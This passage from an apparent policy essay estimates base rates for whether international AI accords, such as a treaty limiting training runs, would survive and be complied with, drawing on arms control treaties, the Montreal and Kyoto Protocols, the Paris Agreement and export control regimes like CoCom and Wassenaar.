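None of these datasets includes the weapons that nobody tried to limit. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, examine failed as well as successful attempts, from the crossbow to cluster munitions. They say that arms control is the exception, and that they are asking why it sometimes succeeds rather than why it is rare. Someone forecasting whether states will ever negotiate over training runs would need to count the weapons on which states never negotiated, but those cases are no longer relevant once a text has been proposed.

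### How the rate changes with the denominator

Budlong used Kreps's data to study how long agreements last. Of 48 proposed agreements, 29 had entered into force. Budlong dropped the other 19, which made sense for that study because an agreement that never took effect has no lifespan to measure. Budlong classed 22 of the 29 as long because they lasted more than 24 years.

| Cases in the denominator | Number | Share lasting more than 24 years |
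|---|---|---|
| Proposed agreements | 48 | 46% |
| Signed agreements | 31 to 48 | 46% to 71% |
| Agreements that entered into force | 29 | 76% |

The middle row is a range because Budlong does not count the signed agreements. The minimum of 31 is the 29 plus SALT II and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, assuming Kreps's list includes both. A forecaster with Kreps's file could replace the range with an exact figure after deciding how to treat entries that nobody signs, such as a UN Security Council resolution.

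The forecast for the training treaty should start from the top row, and even 46% is probably too high. Governments have surely suggested more than 48 arms control ideas since 1945, so the list presumably includes only proposals that had already made some progress, while the training treaty is still hypothetical.

Removing famous cases could shift the estimate by about five percentage points, compared with 30 for survivorship bias. Six of the agreements that Budlong counts have their own guides on the Arms Control Association's site: the NPT, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the European conventional forces treaty, START I and the 2002 Moscow Treaty on strategic weapons. Budlong classes all but the last as long. Without the six, the rate per agreement in force is 17 out of 23, or 74%, and the rate per proposal is 17 out of 42, or 40%. Also removing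 the test-ban treaty, a famous failure, brings the rate per proposal to 41%.

Another problem with the 76% is that all seven agreements that fell short entered into force in 1997 or later, so by 2021 they had not had time to pass 24 years. Every agreement that was old enough had passed, 22 out of 22. This is partly because Budlong treats an agreement as still in force if a later one absorbed it. The SALT I freeze on missile numbers was meant to last five years, and START I expired after 15, yet both count as having passed 24 years. Scoring those two by their own dates gives 20 out of 22, and adding the Agreed Framework gives 20 out of 23, or 87%. How to treat successors depends on the question. Budlong's rule would suit the criterion suggested earlier for the US–China channel, which allows a replacement.

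Individual entries need checking too. Budlong lists the "Trilateral Comprehensive Test Ban Negotiations" as in force since 1997, but those talks took place in the late 1970s and ended without a treaty, so the label is probably a mistake. In a list of 29, one wrong entry can move the rate by about three percentage points.

### Why one might still prefer the famous cases

Famous treaties are better documented. A forecaster can find out whether the parties to the INF Treaty cheated, who complained and what happened next, while an obscure agreement may have left little more than two dates. The stakes of famous treaties are also closer to those of AI. Many of the works that Hatz reviewed justify the nuclear comparison by arguing that no other technology offers as good a precedent for global catastrophe. Mongolia's nuclear-weapon-free zone counts as one case in Budlong's list, just as the NPT does,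 but it provides very little evidence about whether Washington and Beijing would stop a training run.

Measuring compliance requires much better documentation than measuring survival, so a forecaster can reasonably take the survival rate from the full list and the compliance rate from the well-documented agreements. The forecaster should then check whether the well-documented agreements also lasted longer than the rest. If they did, their compliance rate is probably higher than that of the other agreements.

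High stakes are a good reason to narrow the class, provided that the restriction is written into the inclusion rule and applies to failures as well. A rule limited to weapons that could decide a war between great powers would include the NPT, along with failures such as the Baruch Plan and SALT II. It might leave only ten cases. With a rate near 50%, the standard error would then be about 16 percentage points. That seems acceptable for the training treaty, since a larger list would consist mostly of agreements that required much less of the great powers.

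The argument is weaker for the US–China channel. The famous example of such a channel is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. To estimate how often these channels stop being used, a forecaster needs to include the obscure ones.

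## Arms control agreements as the reference class

The main parties to a treaty limiting training runs would be military rivals afraid of being cheated, as the United States and the Soviet Union were when they negotiated over missiles. A state that keeps an arms agreement while its rival cheats could lose a war, rather than just the money it would lose if a trade partner cheated. Fear of being cheated in this way is the main reason to use arms control as the reference class.

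As in earlier arms control, inspectors who see enough to confirm compliance with an AI agreement may also see weaknesses that would help the other side in a war. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, by Lamberth and Scharre, cites work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman on how this problem helps explain why rivals so rarely limit their arms. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, adds that in both fields a treaty has to restrict companies as well as governments, and inspectors have to account for dual-use equipment across a whole country. At the time, Baker thought that states would accept a smaller verification burden for AI than for nuclear weapons, because they gave AI security a fairly low priority, but that this could change.

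### How much oversight the agreements have

The class is more varied than the famous missile treaties suggest. Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, sorted the 128 agreements in the Uppsala database, which date from 1817 to 2021, by how the parties check on one another. They did the work at a two-day research event in April 2026 and used four levels:

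- Verified compliance: an independent body with rights of access can confirm what states report.
- Demonstrated compliance: states report on themselves, and nobody checks.
- Consultation: parties can raise concerns, but no binding procedure follows.
- No oversight at all.

The largest group of agreements, about 50 or nearly 40%, has no oversight. States concluded 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. The inspection experience that makes arms control an attractive precedent therefore comes from a minority of the agreements, and much of it from the decade after the Cold War. An average over two centuries would be a poor guide to whether rivals will agree to inspections in the late 2020s.

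The categories are a little loose. Wan and colleagues list the SALT agreements of the 1970s among the achievements of independent inspection, but under SALT each side relied on its own intelligence, as Lamberth and Scharre point out. Wan and colleagues also call agreements without oversight fragile, but they counted types of oversight and did not measure how long the agreements lasted.

### What counts as success, and what seems to help

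In their survey of historical cases, Scharre and Lamberth call arms control successful when it restrains what states develop, build, deploy or use. They treat success as a matter of degree. The chemical weapons ban counts as a success despite some violators, and the ABM and INF treaties count for as long as they lasted. Because this definition combines compliance, survival and effect, a forecaster can't use their verdicts to calculate a separate rate for any of the three.

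Their explanation of why some cases succeed is more useful. States must want the limit, and it must be feasible. Whether they want it depends mostly on how valuable the weapon is to them and how horrible or destabilising they think it is. The table applies these conditions to the training treaty.

| Condition | Historical example | Training treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Low military value | Most states gave up chemical weapons, but the nuclear powers kept nuclear ones | Unfavourable, since both governments expect frontier AI to matter in war |
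| A clear rule | Complete bans on gas held better than partial limits on submarine warfare | Mixed, since a computing threshold is clear but needs detailed counting rules |
| Ability to comply | German bombers hit central London by mistake in 1940, and restraint over bombing cities collapsed | Favourable, since nobody starts a huge training run by accident |
| Few necessary parties | Many Cold War treaties needed only Washington and Moscow | Favourable while American and Chinese companies lead |
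| A way to check | Satellites could count missile silos | Uncertain, since software is invisible from outside |

The American and Soviet missile treaties had complicated rules, which usually make an agreement less likely to work. Scharre and Lamberth think these treaties worked anyway because only two parties had to agree and because the limits applied to production and deployment in peacetime. The training treaty would share both advantages. But it does worst on military value, which Scharre and Lamberth consider the most important influence on whether states want a limit.

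Scharre and Lamberth also find that legal status makes little difference to success, and that states comply because they fear how a rival would respond. They cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, in which a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Their finding about legal status is compatible with Nyarko's result that Senate-approved treaties outlast executive agreements, because Nyarko measured how long agreements stayed in force, not how much they restrained the parties. But Scharre and Lamberth drew their conditions for success from cases whose outcomes they already knew, so a forecaster can use the conditions to decide which way to adjust a base rate, but not by how much.

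### How arms control agreements end

New START, which capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each, expired. It entered into force in 2011 for ten years, and the two governments used the one extension it allowed in 2021. In 2023 Russia stopped taking part in inspections and data exchanges but promised to respect the limits. Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025) quotes a US official as saying that American intelligence had confirmed that Russia was still within the limits at the end of that year. Russia later offered to observe the limits informally after the treaty ended. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the United States had not responded to the offer when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*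 (DeCamp, 2026) reports that talks on a replacement had not begun by late September.

A forecaster in 2022 should have thought Russia unlikely to exceed New START's warhead limit within a year. The treaty's text allowed no second extension, so the forecaster should also have been almost certain that it would not be in force in March 2026.

The INF Treaty had no expiry date, but it ended in August 2019, when the United States withdrew after years of accusing Russia of having developed a banned missile. An alleged violation does not always lead to withdrawal. The ABM Treaty, which limited defences against missiles, survived the United States' discovery in 1983 that the Soviet Union was building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in breach of it. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) describes how the United States insisted for more than six years that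 the radar come down, until Mikhail Gorbachev's government gave way.

The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 because George W. Bush's administration wanted defences against missiles from countries such as North Korea, which the treaty's negotiators had not had in mind. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in 2025 that they would leave the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines because they had come to fear an attack by Russia, which had never joined the ban. A treaty on AI training could lose members in the same way, without any party cheating, if a country outside it began to catch up.

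States can also defeat the purpose of an agreement without breaking it. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the total tonnage of the five main naval powers' battleships and aircraft carriers. It limited the size of cruisers but not their number, so the navies competed by building more of them. It also did not count carriers under 10,000 tons, and Japan designed the *Ryūjō* to stay below that weight. A 1930 treaty largely closed these gaps, but Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, which lapsed at the end of 1936.

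If a treaty limited only the computing power used for training, better algorithms could have the same effect as the cruisers did. Lamberth and Scharre cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given score on ImageNet, an image recognition test, halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021. At that rate, the requirement would fall by a factor of 2^(60/9), or about 100, in five years. A fixed cap would then allow models that would have needed about 100 times the permitted computing power when the treaty began, so the treaty could last, with every party complying, and still have little effect.

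### A survival rate for treaties between Washington and Moscow

Baker lists six treaties in which the United States and the Soviet Union, or later Russia, limited their nuclear forces or missile defences. All six have ended. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* gives the end dates of START I and of the 2002 Moscow Treaty, which New START replaced.

| Treaty | In force | Years | How it ended |
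|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I interim agreement | 1972–1977 | 5 | Expired |
| ABM Treaty | 1972–2002 | 30 | United States withdrew |
| INF Treaty | 1988–2019 | 31 | United States withdrew |
| START I | 1994–2009 | 15 | Expired |
| Moscow Treaty | 2003–2011 | 8 | Replaced |
| New START | 2011–2026 | 15 | Expired |
| Total | | 104 | |

Six endings in 104 treaty-years give a hazard rate of 5.8% a year, which implies a 74% chance of lasting five years. That is too pessimistic for a treaty with no expiry date in the next five years, because three of the endings came on dates known in advance and a fourth was a replacement. Counting only the other two endings, both withdrawals, gives 2 ÷ 104, or 1.9% a year, and a 91% chance of lasting five years.

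A simpler method is to count how many of the treaties reached their fifth anniversary. All six did, though SALT I barely made it. Since six successes do not justify certainty, a forecaster can use Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, giving 7 ÷ 8, or 88%. About 90% seems a reasonable starting rate for the training treaty once it is in force, compared with the 97% estimated from Nyarko's data for a typical American treaty.

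If the training treaty had a fixed term that expired within the forecast period, the rate should be much lower. The two governments have reached the scheduled end of a limit four times, in 1977, 2009, 2021 and 2026. They had a legal extension or successor ready only in 2021. New START took effect 14 months after START I expired.

The rate is also lower for a treaty that has been signed but is not yet in force. Six of the eight signed treaties, or 75%, entered into force; SALT II and START II never did. Multiplying 75% by 90% gives the training treaty about a two-thirds chance, at signature, of entering into force and then lasting five years.

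Six cases are very few. Even if they were independent, a true five-year survival rate of only 61% would produce six successes about one time in 20. They are not independent, because the same two governments made all of them and often built one treaty on another.

A larger list would not necessarily help. The Congressional Research Service tabulates 19 arms control treaties, of which 18 entered into force. Thirteen of these are multilateral treaties that remain in force, though the United States is not a party to four of them. The other five were between Washington and Moscow or between NATO countries and the former Soviet bloc, and all five have since ended or lost the United States as an active party. The overall survival rate of 72% (13 of 18) describes neither group, and the training treaty has more in common with the second group.

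### Whether the Non-Proliferation Treaty had an effect

The NPT has been in force since 1970, and North Korea is the only state to have announced its withdrawal. In the 1960s many people expected 25 or 30 countries to have nuclear weapons within a few decades, but only nine have them today. The treaty may not be the reason, because states that did not want the bomb had little reason not to join. Von Stein found the same selection effect at the International Monetary Fund.

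A 2016 study by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu found that members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, even after statistical adjustment for differences between states that joined and states that did not. That is better evidence of effect than most treaties have, but it isn't conclusive, because such methods can miss differences that are hard to measure. American security guarantees also gave some countries a reason not to build a bomb, and Iraq came close to developing nuclear weapons despite being a member and undergoing inspections.

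Fuhrmann and Lupu's finding is better evidence about whether countries behind the AI frontier, such as Brazil or South Korea, would comply with the training treaty than about whether the United States or China would. The NPT required most of its members not to acquire nuclear weapons they did not already have, and it let the five recognised nuclear powers keep theirs. Those five promised only to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, and other members have often complained about how little came of it. The training treaty would require restraint from the two leading powers themselves.

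### The case that China would cheat

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026), published by the National Institute for Public Policy, a US think tank, says that "Beijing intends to cheat". Dodge and Hochberg argue that American law would force American companies to obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party could make sure Chinese companies did not. They add that China would gain from slowing everyone down because it is behind. They cite Germany's evasion of the disarmament clauses of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet violations during the Cold War as precedents.

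The point about unequal enforcement is serious. It assumes only that China's leaders have more freedom than American leaders to ignore a treaty at home, not that they are unusually dishonest. Leeds's finding that non-democracies break alliance commitments more often supports it. Dodge and Hochberg also put the chance that any treaty would limit frontier work in autocracies at "essentially zero", but that figure deserves little weight. They did not derive it from a count of cases, and they disclose that an AI model largely wrote the section containing it.

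Koch and colleagues, writing for the same institute, studied four violators in detail: Germany after the First World War, the Soviet Union with its radar, Iraq after 1991 and North Korea. Only the Soviet case ended with a peaceful return to compliance. They chose only cases with a violation, so the four cannot show how common violations are. Koch and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that agreements which nobody ever violated are "rare indeed". That may be true, but even one breach in 30 years would disqualify an agreement. Germany and Iraq had also accepted their terms after losing a war, which Koch and colleagues say makes violation more likely, whereas China would be negotiating the training treaty as an equal.

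Defenders of arms control can point to agreements that held between bitter rivals. Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest verification systems, including those of the INF Treaty, START I and New START. These systems caught all of the few known attempts at serious violation, although successful cheating might remain unknown. Weaker systems missed violations. Even after Russia suspended its participation in New START, Russia and the United States said they would keep notifying each other of missile launches under a 1988 agreement.

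This reply is weakened by how little many of these agreements required. The Congressional Research Service notes that Cold War agreements rarely forced either side to change its planned nuclear forces significantly. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would expect the good compliance seen with such shallow agreements. Kimball, in *New START on the Brink*, credits a series of bilateral agreements with helping to reduce both stockpiles dramatically after the Cold War, but by then both countries had other reasons to cut them.

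The two sides are therefore mostly citing different kinds of agreement. If a treaty limited AI training only above the scale that either country planned to reach soon, the record of modest agreements would justify a high forecast for compliance. If it stopped a training run that one government badly wanted, the forecast should be much lower, but not close to zero, because the two superpowers destroyed about 2,700 missiles between them as the INF Treaty required.

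### Which AI accords the class fits

Arms control is a better reference class for the training treaty than for the other two examples, but its history provides very little evidence about China. The United States and China have never concluded a treaty limiting each other's weapons. They held official talks on nuclear arms control in November 2023, the first since the Obama administration. By June 2024, an American official had said that China had refused a follow-up meeting.

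The 90% survival rate for treaties would be misleading for the US–China AI arrangement, because arms control dialogues can lapse much faster. A US–Russia dialogue on strategic stability began in 2021 and last met in January 2022, a month before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The launch notifications, by contrast, were still going after 35 years. Two dialogues and one notification agreement are far too few for a base rate, but they suggest forecasting the AI dialogue and the incident channel separately, with a higher probability of survival for the channel.

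Arms control agreements are least suitable as a reference class for summit declarations on AI. A government that endorses a declaration gives up no weapons and has little to fear if another government ignores it, so the arms control record of cheating and withdrawal is of little help in forecasting what will happen.

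## Environmental treaties and export control regimes as the reference class

Environmental treaties and export control regimes provide a long record of governments restraining their own industries. This record is relevant to AI accords because private companies train frontier AI models and sell access to them, whereas governments own their missiles. It is not much help in forecasting how a state behaves when it fears losing a war.

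### Why the Montreal Protocol held

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. The chemical industry lobbied against limits for about ten years. Jenish (2025), in *Lessons for COP30*, argues that environmental treaties consistently fail, except for the 1987 Montreal Protocol, whose parties have phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances.

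DuPont, a leading American producer of CFCs, began to support limits on them once it had alternatives that it was well placed to sell. A limit would then move DuPont's customers from one of its products to another. An AI safety standard could work similarly, because a company that had to test its models would still have models to sell, and one that was good at testing might gain on its competitors. A treaty limiting training would not leave companies with a good alternative, because a smaller model is a poor substitute for the larger one a company wanted to train.

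The protocol also made it expensive for countries to stay outside. Parties may not trade in the controlled substances with non-parties, so each country that joined shrank the market for those that had not. In 1997, the OECD described this use of trade restrictions as novel. Members of an AI accord could similarly refuse to sell advanced chips to outsiders, which would give most countries a strong reason to join. This refusal would put less pressure on China, because the United States already restricts chip sales to China and Chinese companies are developing their own chips. Washington could relax its restrictions as a reward for joining, but more chips would speed up the development that the training treaty aimed to slow.

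Poorer countries received extra time and money under the Montreal Protocol. The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* describes separate binding, measurable timetables for developed and developing countries. Richer countries help pay for the change through the Multilateral Fund, which approved projects worth more than $111 million at a single recent meeting, according to the UN Environment Programme's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2026). An AI accord could pay for testing laboratories in the same way. Such funding would matter little for the training treaty, which depends mainly on two countries that can afford to comply.

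The parties to the Montreal Protocol began with modest limits and tightened them. The original text required developed countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the parties agreed to end that use by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996. For substances the protocol already covers, a two-thirds majority can tighten the schedule for everyone without new ratification. An AI accord would need a similar way to tighten its limits, because better algorithms would make a fixed cap on computing power less effective. But neither the United States nor China could outvote the other in a two-party accord, and neither seems likely to let other countries outvote it in a larger one.

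### What Montreal's compliance record is worth

By July 2026, 197 of the 198 parties had reported their figures for 2024. UNEP's summary lists open cases for eight of them (about 4%), ranging from a missing explanation to a confirmed breach. Six others had appeared to be in violation until they corrected their data, so forecasters should avoid resolving a compliance question on the first figures published.

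The wording of a forecasting question also matters. If each of 197 parties independently had a 96% chance of complying in a given year, the chance that all of them complied would be 0.96^197, or about 0.03%. The question "Will any party break the rules?" would almost always resolve as yes, even for one of the most successful treaties.

The parties to the Montreal Protocol usually respond to a breach by asking for an explanation and a plan to correct it, much as Chayes and Chayes would recommend. In November 2025 they went further and suspended HCFC trade with North Korea. HCFCs are the weaker ozone-depleting chemicals that replaced many CFCs. The parties had never used that penalty before. North Korea had exceeded its limits in 2021, 2023 and 2024. UNEP's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2025) reports that its 2024 consumption was about 1% over the limit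 and its production 21% over. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom could reply that the threat of losing trade had existed all along, as one would expect in a treaty that requires a lot.

A bigger problem is that the 96% comes from governments' own reports. In 2018 atmospheric scientists found that CFC-11 emissions were rising, although governments had reported almost no production for years. A 2019 study traced much of the rise to eastern China. *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025), from the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency, points to another discrepancy. Developing countries as a group are ahead of their HCFC targets, yet their reported production has exceeded their reported consumption every year since 2014. The total surplus equals about a year and a half of consumption at the latest rate. Lawful exports to richer countries could explain some of it,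 so the figures do not prove cheating.

The CFC-11 case was discovered because anyone with the right instruments can measure the gas in the air. But this monitoring depends on a few governments. IISD reported that several parties at talks in July 2025 warned against relying on one country for most atmospheric monitoring, after an environmental group had pointed to impending cuts at two American agencies. Training runs leave no comparable trace in the air, so a 96% compliance rate based on self-reports would be even weaker evidence of compliance with an AI accord.

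### Kyoto, where everyone who stayed complied

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set limits on greenhouse gas emissions for 38 developed and formerly communist countries. *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016) examined the final data for the protocol's first period, 2008 to 2012. Of the 36 countries that took part fully, nine emitted more than their targets allowed. All nine still complied, because the rules let them cover the excess with emission units from elsewhere.

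The two missing countries were the United States, which signed but never ratified, and Canada, which left in December 2012, about two weeks before the period ended. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the excess and cut a further 30% of it in the next period. By leaving, Canada avoided that penalty. Depending on what one counts, the compliance rate could be any of these:

| Definition of compliance | Countries | Rate |
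|---|---|---|
| Met the target after trading, full participants only | 36 of 36 | 100% |
| Met the target through emissions at home, full participants only | 27 of 36 | 75% |
| Met the target through emissions at home, all countries with targets | 27 of 38 | 71% |

The targets were also easy for some countries. Most formerly communist countries had targets based on their emissions around 1990, just before their economies collapsed, so they had spare allowances without doing anything about the climate. Critics call these allowances "hot air". The participants together beat their targets by 2.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, and Shishlov and colleagues put the hot air at 2.2 billion. They estimate that American and Canadian participation would have reduced the surplus by 1 billion. Removing the hot air or including the two countries would not alone have pushed the group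 over its limit, but doing both would have, if the two effects can simply be added.

Ratner's *Why Over-Comply with International Law?* (2022) studied why states exceed their obligations under Kyoto and two other agreements, on parental leave and child labour. Factors unrelated to the institutions explained most over-compliance, and states were more likely to exceed a requirement when doing so was easy. This fits Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's argument about shallow agreements. If the training treaty based its caps on the largest runs that companies had announced, and some companies later scaled back their plans, the caps could exceed the runs those companies would have done anyway, as with Kyoto's "hot air".

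### Paris and the two American exits

The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each country set its own target. Countries therefore had little reason to leave over their targets, but the United States has left twice.

| Event | First exit | Second exit |
|---|---|---|
| President announced or ordered it | 1 June 2017 | 20 January 2025 |
| United States gave formal notice | 4 November 2019 | 27 January 2025 |
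| Exit took effect | 4 November 2020 | 27 January 2026 |
| United States rejoined | 19 February 2021 | — |

Most of these dates come from a timeline by Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program (EELP). The exit clause explains the gaps between them. According to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2025), the official notice of the second exit, a party can give notice only after three years in the agreement and must then wait another year. The first time, the United States gave notice as soon as it was allowed to. So a forecaster who was asked in June 2017 whether the United States would still be a party three years later should have said that it very probably would, even though Donald Trump had just announced that it would withdraw.

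If an AI treaty's withdrawal clause prevented any party from lawfully leaving in the first four years, a forecaster who assumed the same chance of exit every year would overestimate exits in that period. The forecaster would probably also underestimate exits in the fifth year, when any withdrawals the clause had delayed could take effect.

The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice, each time after less than five years of membership. Two exits in about nine years give a hazard of 22% a year, far above any rate for treaties in general. But that figure comes from one country in one treaty, and the treaty stands out because that country left. The Paris Agreement survived both exits, whereas the training treaty would probably not survive the loss of the United States.

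Rejoining the Paris Agreement may also take longer than the 30 days it took in 2021. In February 2026 the United States gave notice that it would also leave the parent treaty, the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, effective 27 February 2027, according to a United Nations notice of the same name (2026). Only parties to the convention can join Paris, so a future president would first have to bring the country back into the convention.

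### A compliance score for 23 environmental regimes

These three treaties are all famous, but a base rate should also include obscure ones. The International Regimes Database, which Helmut Breitmeier, Oran Young and Michael Zürn published in 2006, covers 23 environmental regimes, on subjects from whaling and tropical timber to oil pollution from ships. The project divided the regimes into 92 parts, and experts answered more than 200 questions about each part. For most parts, two experts answered independently, which gave 172 sets of answers.

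In *The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes*, Breitmeier, Underdal and Young (2011) report averages on a scale from 0, where every case gets the lowest possible score, to 1, where every case gets the highest. The average was 0.79 for compliance and 0.63 for improvement in the underlying environmental problem. A compliance average of 0.79 could reflect fairly good compliance everywhere, or perfect compliance in most regimes and very poor compliance in the rest, so it doesn't mean that 79% of states complied. The database includes only regimes that were still operating in 1998, so 0.79 is probably too high for a new accord, and a forecaster can't use the database to estimate a survival rate.

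Breitmeier and colleagues found that regimes with deeper or denser rules scored higher on compliance, which seems to contradict Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, but the way they calculated the score weakens this evidence. According to *The International Regimes Database*, a guide to the data, they multiplied how far members conformed to the rules by how much the regime caused that conformity. A shallow agreement whose members would have behaved the same way without it therefore scores zero, even if every member complies. Deep regimes may score higher because they changed more behaviour, rather than because their members complied more often. The database does provide some evidence that regimes influence states, since the experts thought the regime had a large effect on what states did in 52 of the 80 cases where they met or exceeded the requirements.

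The same article reports odds from a smaller project, with 37 usable cases, that are more useful to a forecaster. When a capable institution dealt with a well-understood problem and states' interests did not conflict much, the odds of a significant or major improvement in behaviour were 19 to 1, or 95%. When a weak institution dealt with a poorly understood problem and states' interests did conflict, the odds were 1 to 8, or 11%. Both figures are rough because there were so few cases. The training treaty has the second kind of problem, since experts disagree about the dangers and each side would gain if only the other stopped. A strong inspectorate could raise the treaty's chances above 11%, but these data would not justify a forecast of 95%.

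### CoCom and Wassenaar

From 1950 to 1994, the United States and its allies coordinated limits on selling strategic goods to communist countries through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. CoCom was not based on a treaty. Its members, 17 by the end, shared an adversary, and most of them depended on American protection. A member that wanted to sell an embargoed item had to ask the others for an exception, and any of them could veto it.

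Companies still got around the controls. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union machine tools and control systems that could make quieter submarine propellers. Officials learned of the sales only after an employee of a trading company reported them. CoCom had no inspectors, so nobody knows how many similar sales went undetected, and a compliance rate based on the known cases would be too high.

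After the Cold War, CoCom's members wanted to give Russia easier access to high technology. NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement* describes how they began negotiating a successor to CoCom in November 1993 and agreed to keep applying their controls in the meantime. Russia was a founding member of that successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement.

Wassenaar also requires consensus, but its members decide for themselves which sales to license, so one objection can't stop a sale as it could in CoCom. It can stop the group from adding an item to its control lists. Since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia has had a strong reason to object, because many of the proposed controls would cover goods useful to its army. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* reports that a Russian veto blocked several additions in 2025. Russia has also kept Montenegro out, according to The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro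 from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025).

The other members have mostly worked around Russia. In late 2024 WorldECR (2024) reported that the United States and its allies were considering a "Wassenaar minus one". Russia was still a member a year later, but SIPRI found that more and more states had adopted the blocked controls on their own. In September 2026 the European Union added chipmaking equipment and advanced computing chips to its list. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) says the update combined decisions by Wassenaar and two other regimes with further commitments EU members had accepted within Wassenaar.

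### Why these regimes outlast their members' commitment

Export control regimes hardly ever end. The table counts CoCom and the four main regimes that exist today.

| Regime | Goods | Operating | Years to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom | Strategic goods | 1950–1994 | 44 |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Nuclear | since 1975 | 51 |
| Australia Group | Chemical and biological | since 1985 | 41 |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | Missiles | since 1987 | 39 |
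| Wassenaar Arrangement | Conventional arms and dual-use goods | since 1996 | 30 |
| Total | | | 205 |

One ending in a combined 205 years across the five regimes implies an annual hazard of about 0.5%, or a 98% chance of lasting five years. If Wassenaar counts as CoCom's continuation, none of the regimes has ended. Five well-known regimes are a small sample that probably overstates how long such regimes last, but the 98% is close to the 97% for international organisations in general.

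Compliance can get much worse without changing that figure. A government that wants to allow a doubtful sale can usually license it under its own law without leaving the regime. If it left, it would lose its veto and its access to the information that members share. The other members cannot easily expel it because the regime works by consensus, and they have little reason to abolish the regime when they can add their own controls. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, give Russia's blocking of list updates as their example of non-compliance with Wassenaar. But the consensus rule allows any member to object, so a strict count of broken rules might exclude even this.

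The lists also go out of date. If new types replaced a tenth of all sensitive goods each year and members couldn't agree to add any of them, a list that began complete would cover 59% (0.9^5) of sensitive goods after five years, even if every member applied it perfectly. Wassenaar has not reached that point, since its members updated their lists when they met in December 2025 (Wassenaar Arrangement, *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes*, 2025). But a forecaster who gives the regime a 98% chance of surviving five years still needs a separate estimate of how much of the relevant trade it will cover.

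Meetings don't always show whether members still follow the rules. The Nuclear Suppliers Group held no plenary between 1978 and 1991, so the ten-year rule in von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's data would have counted it as dead, although members went on using its guidelines.

### When the target is also a party

The target of an export control regime has promised nothing, so it cannot break the agreement, however hard it tries to get the goods. In the training treaty, the United States and China would each be the other's target, and each would give up a capability of its own. Each would also gain far more by cheating than the price of a few machine tools. CoCom's record is therefore evidence about whether Japan or the Netherlands will keep chipmaking machines from China, but not about whether China will limit itself.

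Including the target of export controls in the regime can go wrong. Russia, CoCom's former target, was an ordinary member of Wassenaar while relations were good, but its veto became a serious problem when they broke down. Although this is only one case, China, as a member, would have the same power in any AI accord that needed consensus to update its rules.

Chip controls among allies fit this class much better, and CoCom's disputes are as relevant to them as its longevity. In 1982 Ronald Reagan extended American controls to European companies supplying a Soviet gas pipeline, then dropped them five months later after the allies protested. Allies are now in a similar dispute over the MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress that would extend American controls on chipmaking equipment to European companies. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the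 objections of the Dutch government, whose country is home to the equipment maker ASML. By the end of November, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden had backed the Dutch. *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (Xinhua, 2026) quotes the EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, as saying that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". A forecaster could reasonably assign a probability of 95% or more to some allied coordination on chips lasting five years, but a much lower one to every ally applying the controls that the US government wants.

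Environmental treaties are the better class for a binding safety standard that many countries apply to their own AI companies. About 80%, between Kyoto's 71% and Montreal's 96%, seems a fair starting estimate of the chance that a typical party meets such a standard. The estimate should be higher if companies can comply without giving up a product, and lower if the only evidence will be governments' own reports. Neither class fits the US–China dialogue and incident channel, which do not restrict any company's business.

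Export controls could still be the right class for one kind of US–China accord. If the two countries agreed to keep certain dangerous models away from terrorists or third countries, both would be suppliers and neither would be a target. The United States and the Soviet Union were in that position in 1975, when they helped found the Nuclear Suppliers Group during the Cold War.

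## Non-binding pledges between states as the reference class

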